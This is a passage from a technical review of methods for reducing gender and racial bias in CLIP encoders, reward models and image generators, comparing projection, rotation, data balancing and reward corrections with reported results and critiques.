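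Dehdashtian and colleagues use kernels, which let a correction be a curved function of the embedding. They learn one map for pictures and one for texts, with outputs $Z_I$ and $Z_T$. To measure how strongly an output $Z$ depends on an attribute $S$, they add up squared covariances:

$$\text{Dep}(Z,S) = \sum_j \sum_{\beta} \text{Cov}\big(Z_j, \beta(S)\big)^2$$

Here $Z_j$ is one coordinate of the output, and $\beta$ runs over a set of functions of the attribute. With $Y$ for the label that the user wants to predict, the two maps maximise

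$$\text{Dep}(Z_I,Y) + \text{Dep}(Z_T,Y) - \tau_I\,\text{Dep}(Z_I,S) - \tau_T\,\text{Dep}(Z_T,S) + \tau_z\,\text{Dep}(Z_I,Z_T)$$

The last term keeps pictures and texts aligned. With one map held fixed, the best choice for the other solves an eigenvalue problem, so the program alternates between optimizing the two. Training on CelebA took 222 seconds, compared with 20,602 for a competing method that trains a small network. Without human labels, the method starts from CLIP's predictions of $Y$ and $S$. It updates the predictions of $Y$ after each round but keeps those of $S$, because the method is removing the information needed to predict $S$.

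On FairFace, the gender skew fell from 0.206 to 0.097 for ViT-B/32 and to 0.099 for ViT-L/14. The racial skew fell from 0.743 to 0.408 for ViT-B/32 and from 0.768 to 0.428 for ViT-L/14. In the hair-colour test, without human labels, ViT-L/14's accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 72.8% to 86.1%, and its average accuracy rose from 87.6% to 88.0%. With another CLIP model, ResNet-50, calibrated projection narrowed the gap between the average and the worst group further, to 2.2 points compared with 4.3.

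The paper describes its measure as covering all linear and non-linear relations, which is too strong for an attribute with two values. Every function of such an attribute is a constant plus a multiple of the attribute, so the measure is zero whenever both groups have the same average output. For example, if the output were −1 for half the men, 1 for the other half and 0 for all the women, the measure would be zero even though the output would show which group each person belonged to.

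Such traces can affect a filter even though they don't affect average cosine scores. In the example, a cut-off at 0.5 would keep half the men and none of the women.

### Balancing the training data

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 models to test how balanced data affects bias. They distinguish representation bias, such as a general preference for the label "man" over "woman", from association bias, such as linking nurses with women.

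Their algorithm gives each picture-caption pair a probability $q$ of staying in the data. Let $s$ be 1 if the pair shows or mentions a woman, $\pi$ the desired share of women, and $y$ be 1 if an occupation appears. The algorithm then looks for values of $q$ that nearly satisfy

$$\text{mean}\big[q(s-\pi)\big] = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{mean}\big[q(s-\pi)\,y\big] = 0$$

Suppose 500 pictures of men include 80 doctors and 500 pictures of women include 20. Dropping 60 male doctors balances the doctors but leaves more women than men overall. Also dropping 60 women who aren't doctors leaves 440 men and 440 women, with 20 doctors in each group. In the study, about 90% of the data remained.

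Representation bias depended on the data the model saw last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, so a short round of fine-tuning had less effect on it. Also removing correlations between gender and related objects, such as briefcases and computers, helped reduce representation bias but made association bias harder to remove, probably because the algorithm could not meet all the conditions at once.

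Balancing improved classification and worsened retrieval. The algorithm mostly dropped pictures of people, who are rare in ImageNet but appear in over 40% of the pictures in COCO, a common retrieval test. With the newer SigLIP encoder and data from which a quality filter had removed poorly matched pairs, that cost disappeared:

| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Unbalanced data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Association bias, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
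| Association bias, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Association bias, everyday scenes (MIAP) | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet zero-shot accuracy | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| COCO recall, finding the caption | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| COCO recall, finding the picture | 73.4% | 73.7% |

The bias scores come from a test in which the encoder matched an occupation to either a random man or a random woman. For the most biased occupation, a score of 38.8 means the encoder selected one gender 69% of the time, and 29.9 means 65%, so balancing left most of the association in place.

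### Newer methods remove less

*Wring Out the Bias* (Gerych, Parent and colleagues, 2026) examines the side effect seen with hair length in the worked example. If $v$ is an embedding and $Pv$ is the part that projection deletes, restoring the embedding to its original length multiplies differences in unrelated attributes by $\|v\|/\|v-Pv\|$, which is always above 1. When only the query's embedding is changed, this factor is the same for every picture, so it can't alter their order, but it can change which pictures pass a fixed cut-off.

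Their alternative is to rotate the embedding. They replace $Pv$ with a vector of the same length that is equally close to each group's direction. With two groups, it points midway between "man" and "woman", and no rescaling is necessary. They corrected CLIP for gender and then measured gaps in hair-colour accuracy for other attributes too:

| Method | Worst accuracy by gender | Gender gap | Age gap | Skin-tone gap |
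|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 72.8% | 17.0 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Projection | 78.9% | 11.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Rotation | 80.6% | 9.2 | 4.1 | 8.9 |
| FairerCLIP | 84.8% | 11.7 | 13.5 | 12.8 |

Every method increased the gaps for age and skin tone. Rotation did better than projection on age but worse on skin tone. The theory rules out side effects only for attributes whose directions are at right angles to the gender direction.

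*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes two other changes to projection. First, it uses the difference between the embeddings of prompts such as "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" as the direction to remove, averaging over several wordings of each prompt written by a language model. Removing the prompts' whole embeddings would also remove much of what they share, including "doctor". Second, it removes only part of the attribute, using a formula that balances how much of the attribute remains against how much the embedding changes.

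For a picture at (0.6, 0.8), their formula gives about (0.24, 0.97), which keeps 40% of the gender coordinate. Applying it to the text at (0.28, 0.96) as well reduces the gap in the first example from 0.336 to 0.052. Partial removal works better when applied to both pictures and texts because the two reductions multiply, so cutting each gender coordinate to about 40% cuts the gap to about 15%. In the Flickr test, correcting only pictures or only texts lowered the skew from 0.203 to about 0.134, and correcting both lowered it to 0.118. Gender is still easy to read from the embeddings because the formula only shrinks its coordinate.

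Lian and colleagues also ran the older methods on ViT-L/14, so the methods can be compared on the same pictures. The FACET gap is the difference, in percentage points, between how often CLIP recognises men's occupations and how often it recognises women's.

| Method | Flickr recall | Flickr gender skew | COCO recall | COCO skew, gender and skin tone combined | FACET gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
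| CLIP | 91.0% | 0.203 | 83.8% | 0.134 | 8.9 |
| Projection | 84.4% | 0.141 | 74.5% | 0.136 | 9.0 |
| Calibrated projection | 85.3% | 0.143 | 75.2% | 0.138 | 9.2 |
| Adversarial prompts | 87.2% | 0.129 | 77.2% | 0.128 | |
| FairerCLIP | 87.9% | 0.122 | 76.8% | 0.102 | 9.2 |
| Lian and colleagues | 90.4% | 0.118 | 81.1% | 0.101 | 8.3 |

Retrieval skew falls by up to two fifths, but the classification gap barely changes. *PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) learns a projection from scene descriptions written by a language model and has the smallest FACET gap in the comparison, 8.1. *Target Bias Is All You Need* (Jang et al.) also starts from texts written by a language model, but uses them to split each picture's embedding into a biased part and a neutral part.

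The older methods may look worse on these tests than they would elsewhere. Lian and colleagues note that several of them learned their corrections from close-up faces, while the test images show whole scenes.

### When the prompt asks for the attribute

Some searches, such as "a mother", depend on information about gender. Full projection removes that information, so the two pictures in the first example would also score the same for "a female doctor". Standard tests can miss this loss. For example, Zhao and colleagues made the Flickr captions gender-neutral before measuring recall, so information about gender could hardly improve the result.

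One remedy is to correct only the queries that don't specify the attribute, as *BioPro* (2025) does for "difference-aware" fairness. Learned prompts make this easy because they leave the image embeddings unchanged, and a program can omit the two learned vectors when a query names a gender. Balancing the training data also avoids most of the problem. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found no significant difference between models trained on balanced data and ordinary models in how well they recognised men and women.

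### Combined groups

A correction can balance gender and skin tone separately and still fail for combinations of the two. If the top 100 results are 50 light-skinned men and 50 dark-skinned women, the skew is zero for both gender and skin tone, but there are no light-skinned women or dark-skinned men. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for this.

Projection reduced gender skew on Flickr but slightly increased the combined skew in the COCO column above. Lian and colleagues' method lowered that combined skew by a quarter, but it helped less in their hair-colour test, which combined gender with age. For the hair colour with the larger disparity, the average difference in accuracy between pairs of the four groups fell from 45.0 to 40.1 points.

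### The choice of test pictures

The same correction can lower measured bias on one image collection and raise it on another. Plain projection raised ViT-L/14's gender skew on FairFace from 0.206 to 0.349 but lowered it on Flickr from 0.203 to 0.141. The queries differed as well as the pictures, so either could be the reason. Ramos and colleagues had already found that the ranking of encoders by bias changes with the pictures. The embedding coordinates that carry the most information about gender also vary between collections. Of the top 100 in FairFace, only 40 were also in the top 100 in FACET, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

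Testing a debiasing method on another collection of images helps. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) does this with FACET, after testing on two sets of face images.

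## Experiments on whether fixes carry downstream

Researchers usually test a debiasing method on the corrected encoder. Training a reward model or generator that uses the encoder could bring the bias back. In fewer experiments, researchers correct a model at one stage and measure bias at a later one.

### Correcting a model before fine-tuning it

Steed and colleagues ran the best-known test, on text. Before they fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise occupations or flag toxic comments, they altered the model in one of three ways. They replaced its trained weights with random ones, added noise to its word embeddings, or applied SentDebias, a projection method. SentDebias finds a few directions $v_j$ that carry the bias and subtracts a word embedding's components along them:

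$$\hat{h} = h - \gamma \sum_j \langle h, v_j \rangle\, v_j$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this deletes the components. Steed and colleagues tried values from −50 to 50.

SentDebias reduced the model's own association between occupations and pronouns, but the gender gaps of the fine-tuned classifier stayed about the same. The classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often from biographies with "he" as from those with "she". Across occupations, the gaps at $\gamma = 50$ correlated at 0.96 with those of the uncorrected model.

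Setting $\gamma = 50$ turns a component of 1 into −49, so the information about gender is still there with its sign reversed, and fine-tuning can learn to reverse it again. This makes the result at that setting less surprising. The result at $\gamma = 1$ is the better test of removal because that setting reduces the component to 0.

Replacing the pretrained weights with random ones also made little difference to bias. For occupations, the gaps in the randomised models correlated at 0.93 with those in the ordinary model, so the biographies used for fine-tuning were enough to teach most of the pattern. For toxic comments, the correlation was 0.64, and the typical bias shrank a little, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not. Accuracy without pretraining was only 67.4%, compared with 94.3% for the ordinary model.

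Jin and colleagues (2020) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They first trained a language model on one task with an added objective that reduced bias. Then they replaced its last layer and fine-tuned the whole model on another task, without trying to reduce bias further. They report that the second model was also less biased in tests covering hate speech, toxicity, occupations and pronoun resolution.

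The two results may be compatible, because SentDebias edits word embeddings, while Jin and colleagues retrained the encoder on a task similar to the later one. Steed and colleagues see Jin and colleagues' result as support for their own view, because the correction was done by fine-tuning.

### How much new data overwrites an old bias

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) asked the same question about images. They trained one model to tell men from women in CelebA, which made it strongly gendered, and three control models to recognise hats, bangs and chubby faces. Then they fine-tuned every layer of each model to recognise 11 other attributes from 1,024 images.

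The measure of bias compared how often the classifier wrongly detected an attribute in women and in men. Starting from the gendered model made the classifier more biased than starting from the worst control for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes, but not for the other seven attributes. The starting model mattered more when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the new data, and when it was harder to see than gender.

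With more data, the gendered and control models became equally biased, after about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. These numbers don't apply directly to reward models, where only some comparisons contain information about gender.

Wang and Russakovsky also changed the mix of the new data. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. The researchers raised that share in the training pictures but not in the test pictures:

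| Women's share of positive training examples | Ranking accuracy (AUC) | False positives, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | −27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | −5 points |

AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random picture with the attribute above a random one without it. A modest change in the data removed almost half the bias without visibly reducing accuracy. Reweighting the existing pictures, without adding any, also helped, but less. At 40%, reweighting left a gap of 17 points.

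In a test on household objects, changing a few fine-tuning pictures likewise improved recognition more than changing the whole pretraining set. A model pretrained on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from wealthy countries, recognised 8.4% of objects in a more varied collection after fine-tuning on 128 pictures. A model pretrained on more diverse data recognised 13.1%. Doubling the share of varied pictures in the fine-tuning data from 10% to 20% raised the ImageNet model's score to 21.7%.

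Steed and colleagues had less success with this approach. They balanced the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, but the fine-tuned model's gaps hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two versions. They point out that resampling changes the counts but not the sentences in which the words appear. Preference data could have the same problem. If images of men and women are preferred equally often but the women in the preferred images are all dressed for a photo shoot, a reward model can still learn to associate women with such clothes.

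Both studies retrained the whole network. Wang and Russakovsky describe their results as an upper limit on what fine-tuning can do, and suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent biases because they froze some layers.

### A corrected CLIP inside a larger model

Captioning systems often keep CLIP frozen and train only the parts after it. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) tests bias fixes on CLIP-CAP, a captioner that feeds CLIP embeddings into the language model GPT-2. The researchers correct the embeddings with several methods, then train a small network and some of GPT-2's layers on captions from COCO. In a separate version, they leave the embeddings unchanged and replace words such as "man" with "person" in the training captions.

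One of the corrections, fair PCA, projects the data so that no linear function of the result is correlated with gender, while keeping as much of the data as possible. On CLIP without further training, fair PCA reduced both gender and racial gaps and mostly preserved accuracy.

Captioning is harder to correct because the training captions still contain gendered words. If 80% of the surfers in those captions are men, a captioner that receives no information about gender is likely to write "man" for any picture with a surfboard. A perfect correction of the encoder could therefore make the captions *more* stereotyped. Training on neutral captions avoids this problem. *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024), which introduced SFID, gives an example of the desired result, in which CLIP-CAP with SFID describes a picture as "a person on a surfboard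 in the water".

The LAION aesthetic predictor is a simpler case because its head is linear. The second version has several layers, but it is still linear because there is nothing nonlinear between them. If a projection gave a set of pictures of men and a set of pictures of women the same average embedding, a head retrained on biased ratings would still give both sets the same average score.

Models that answer questions about pictures have more places where a bias can arise. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) tests where gender bias arises in CLIP and in PaliGemma2, a vision-language model from Google, by correcting one part at a time. One of its two methods is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds training examples with the gender changed. In one test of CLIP, correcting only the image encoder reduced the gender gap in accuracy to zero. In a harder test, correcting only the image encoder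 left a gap of 0.08, while correcting only the text encoder left a gap of 0.17. For PaliGemma2, correcting only the text side reduced the gap to 0.01.

*Freeze and Reveal* concludes that most of CLIP's bias is in its image encoder and most of PaliGemma2's is in its text component. Its results don't quite establish this, because one part of a network can learn to compensate for a bias that arises in another, so the best part to repair need not be the source. For anyone building an AI judge, it matters more that the repair worked on a different part of each model.

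Other recent fixes act on the larger model as a whole. *BioPro* uses selective projection when LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT write captions. It had the best combined score for not guessing gender when a picture leaves it unclear and keeping it when it is visible, and caption quality hardly changed. *ViD* (2026) gives the picture more weight in the model's attention, so that a language model's expectations don't lead it to describe a female guard as a man. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026) intervenes while the model chooses its words. It reduced a measure of stereotyped language from 9.34 to 5.27 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 11.68 to 6.50 for Qwen3-VL. These results give little evidence about whether a corrected encoder would have helped, but they suggest that developers can reduce a judge's bias without changing its encoder.

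### Correcting a generator's text encoder

Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP text encoder to turn the prompt into an embedding, which guides a much larger noise prediction network. Several methods correct this embedding without changing the larger network. Chuang and colleagues multiply it by the same kind of projection matrix they use for retrieval. *FairImagen* (2025) applies fair PCA, using example prompts that name a gender or race to find the directions.

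Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LightFair*, retrain the text encoder itself through a small set of added weights. They start by generating pictures of, for example, male and female CEOs and averaging the CLIP embeddings of each group. The training then moves the embedding of the neutral prompt until it is equally close to both averages. With $s_i$ for its cosine similarity to the average of group $i$, $\bar{s}$ for the mean of these similarities and $k$ for the number of groups, the main loss is their standard deviation:

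$$\ell_o = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(s_i - \bar{s})^2}$$

If "CEO" has a similarity of 0.27 to the pictures of men and 0.23 to the pictures of women, the loss is 0.02. If both similarities are 0.25, the loss is zero. A second loss penalizes any difference between how well "male CEO" fits pictures of men and how well "female CEO" fits pictures of women. A third keeps the neutral prompt close to the pictures in general.

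Backgrounds can distort the averages, since a picture of a receptionist also contains a desk and a door. Han and colleagues therefore give more weight to the parts of the picture that match the prompt. In their step-by-step test, this lowered the gender bias score from 0.45 to 0.34. The score started at 0.70, so this step accounted for nearly a third of the total improvement. This suggests that much of the difference between two groups of pictures comes from something other than the people in them.

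When generating a picture, they use the original encoder for the first quarter of denoising and the corrected one for the rest. This protects quality while keeping most of the correction, because the general layout forms early and gender is barely recognisable until later.

The table compares the bias scores for prompts of the form "Photo portrait of a doctor, a person", with lower scores meaning more equal shares:

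| Generator and attribute | Original | Projection by Chuang and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, gender | 0.73 | | 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, race | 0.54 | | 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, gender | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, race | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

If the gender score is the difference between the two shares, 0.73 means a split of about 87 to 13 and 0.30 means 65 to 35. The projection also worked, but its pictures matched the prompts less well, with a CLIP score of 28.2 against 29.9 for the original generator. Han and colleagues' method scored 30.8, though this comparison somewhat favours their method because they trained their encoder with CLIP similarities.

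The improvement was much smaller for ordinary prompts. On 30 prompts about occupations from the LAION-Aesthetics dataset, Stable Diffusion 1.5's gender score fell only from 0.61 to 0.48. For portraits of three people, Stable Diffusion 2.1's score fell from 0.70 to 0.62. The correction seems to depend on the wording the researchers trained it on.

Han and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, distances in the embedding space are equal if and only if shares among the generated pictures are equal. The remaining score of 0.30 means that training did not fully equalise the distances or that the assumptions don't hold exactly.

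### Does denoising enlarge the bias?

Han and colleagues claim that the noise prediction network amplifies the text encoder's bias. They measured how much closer the text "CEO" lies to "male CEO" than to "female CEO", and did the same for five other occupations. The difference was larger when they used the average embeddings of the generated pictures instead of the text.

These are not the same measure, because one compares texts with texts and the other pictures with pictures. Suppose the average embeddings of the male and female pictures have length 1 and a cosine of $c$, and the generator draws men for a share $p$ of neutral prompts. The average neutral picture is then a mixture of the two, and the difference in its dot products with them is

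$$(2p - 1)(1 - c)$$

With 90% men, this is 0.16 if $c$ is 0.80 but 0.04 if $c$ is 0.95, even though the generator is equally skewed in both cases. Comparing it with the text number can therefore show amplification or reduction, depending on how far apart CLIP places pictures of men and women.

Their other evidence is better. Across 80 occupations, with 500 pictures each, generators produced more unequal numbers of men and women when the prompt's embedding was closer to one gender's pictures. Correcting the text embeddings without changing the noise prediction network made the pictures more balanced. This is direct evidence that bias passes from an encoder to a generator. It is still unclear whether the generator magnifies the bias, and measuring the shares of men and women at several strengths of correction would be a better way to find out.

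### Removing demographic directions from a reward

Correcting the generator's text encoder does not change the reward model that developers may use afterwards. *Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, corrects the reward instead. The method trains a linear classifier once to find the directions in a CLIP-based reward's image features that predict perceived race and gender. It then removes those directions by projection before computing each reward.

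Developers can use the corrected reward in two common kinds of preference training, one based on pairs of pictures and the other on larger groups, and they don't need demographic labels while the generator trains. In experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the method restored most of the racial and gender diversity that preference training had removed, while preserving fit to the prompt and quality as measured by other reward models.

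This result is encouraging because optimisation is a demanding test of a fix. Removing one direction from static embeddings leaves plenty of information about gender, and a generator trained against a reward could in principle exploit whatever remains.

The paper measures diversity by entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split between two groups and 0 if only one appears. Restoring the lost entropy returns the split to that of the original generator, which may itself be uneven. If men make up 70% of the people a generator draws before preference training and 90% afterwards, its entropy falls from 0.88 to 0.47 bits. Recovering 80% of that loss would bring the share of men back to about 76%.

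### Correcting the final score

Mannering and colleagues make their correction at the very end. They leave the reward model unchanged and adjust its score $S$ according to the attractiveness $A$ that a separate network predicts for the face:

$$\hat{S} = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

They choose the two numbers $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to minimise

$$\|S - \hat{S}\|^2 + \lambda\, I(A; \hat{S})$$

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The weight $\lambda$ is eight times the variance of the original scores.

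The researchers generated 10,000 faces with each of five image generators. For each combination of generator and reward model, they fitted the correction on 1,000 pictures and tested it on the other 9,000. With HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. These are the results for all four reward models:

| Reward model | Average correlation before | Average correlation after | Range after |
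|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.23 | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| HPSv3 | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
| MPS | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.07 |

The correction lowers the score by about a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of attractiveness, which reduces the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09. This change is small enough to make the correction practical for ranking generators or choosing among finished pictures.

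Mannering and colleagues did not use the corrected scores to train a generator, and the correction would probably work less well there. Optimisation moves pictures far outside the range on which they fitted the correction. When they optimised PixArt-α's pictures of "an unattractive face" against HPSv2.1, predicted attractiveness rose by about five of its original standard deviations, and the score rose by about seven of its own. A correction that removed a correlation of 0.23 would lower the score by only about 1.2 standard deviations, which might not stop the drift towards attractive faces. This estimate is rough because the correlation comes from other generators and prompts, and some of the increase reflects cleaner pictures.

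A generator could also learn to fool the attractiveness network. The corrected score rises when predicted attractiveness falls, so small patterns that lower the prediction without changing the face would increase the reward.

The stated goal is for attractiveness to affect the score only when the prompt asks for it. But the formula does not include the prompt, so users would have to switch off the correction for prompts such as "an attractive face". The test prompts did not mention attractiveness.

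### Why a neutral reward may leave a generator skewed

Even an unbiased reward model might not produce a balanced generator. The video generator that Cai and colleagues tuned already generated men 90% of the time. In theory, tuning with an unbiased reward model would leave that share unchanged, but they expected the imbalance to worsen.

That could happen if the generator draws one group less well. Suppose it was trained mostly on videos of men and draws women slightly less convincingly. A reward that measures only quality would then give the women lower scores. With a reward gap of 0.1 and a penalty of $b = 0.25$, the share of men would rise from 90% to 93%. An imperfect optimiser could also concentrate on the kind of picture the generator already makes most often.

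A reward that favours women can offset the imbalance, but no single preference fits every prompt. The following made-up example uses a reward that divides the odds of a man by nine:

| Prompt | Men before training | With a neutral reward | With a reward that favours women |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Doctor | 70% | 70% | 21% |
| Nurse | 10% | 10% | 1% |

The reward that balances men and women among CEOs nearly eliminates male nurses. Cai and colleagues' results also varied by activity. Videos of people sleeping, stretching and reading changed most relative to the size of the reward models' preferences, whether the reward favoured men or women.

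They suggest looking for the best mixture of training pairs that favour men and pairs that favour women, which one can calculate in the ideal case. With $b = 0.25$, balancing a generator that draws 90% men requires a reward gap of 0.55 in favour of women. A reward model would learn this gap if raters chose the man's picture 37% of the time. A different generator, prompt or penalty would need a different mixture.

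Reward models have difficulty correcting imbalance because they score one picture at a time, and balance is a property of a set of pictures. Neither a picture of a male doctor nor one of a female doctor is wrong by itself. A training objective could address this by scoring a whole batch and penalising unequal shares.

### No experiment covers the whole chain

No study has corrected an image-text encoder, trained a reward model on it, tuned a generator with that reward model and measured the bias at each stage. Neutral Reward Filtering covers the step from reward model to generator. Cai and colleagues followed their artificial labels through a reward model to a generator, but always used the same encoder.

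Existing results suggest that a correction lasts if later training can't change it. Han and colleagues trained nothing after the text encoder. Neutral Reward Filtering keeps its projection in place while the generator trains. Steed and colleagues, in contrast, fine-tuned the whole model on data that contained the same stereotypes. Ghate and colleagues similarly distinguish encoders used directly from encoders that pick up the associations in a new dataset through further training.

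This explanation is plausible but not well tested. The successful corrections mostly concern image generators and the clearest failure concerns text classifiers, so the cases differ in more than the amount of later training. Jin and colleagues' correction is also an exception, because it survived full fine-tuning. Freezing the encoder doesn't guarantee that its differences carry over either, since Ramos and colleagues trained only a connector and found no consistent transfer.

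If the explanation is right, a corrected encoder should help most in the aesthetic predictor, because its CLIP part stays fixed, and less in PickScore, because training on ratings can reintroduce the association. Keeping a projection at PickScore's output during training would be safer than correcting the encoder once at the start. The projection would keep removing the original gender direction, but training could still move the same information into other coordinates.

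Researchers could test whether a fix carries downstream by training PickScore three times on the same comparisons: once from the original encoder, once from an encoder corrected only before training, and once with the projection applied throughout training. They could then score matched images with all three models and use each model to tune a separate copy of the same generator.
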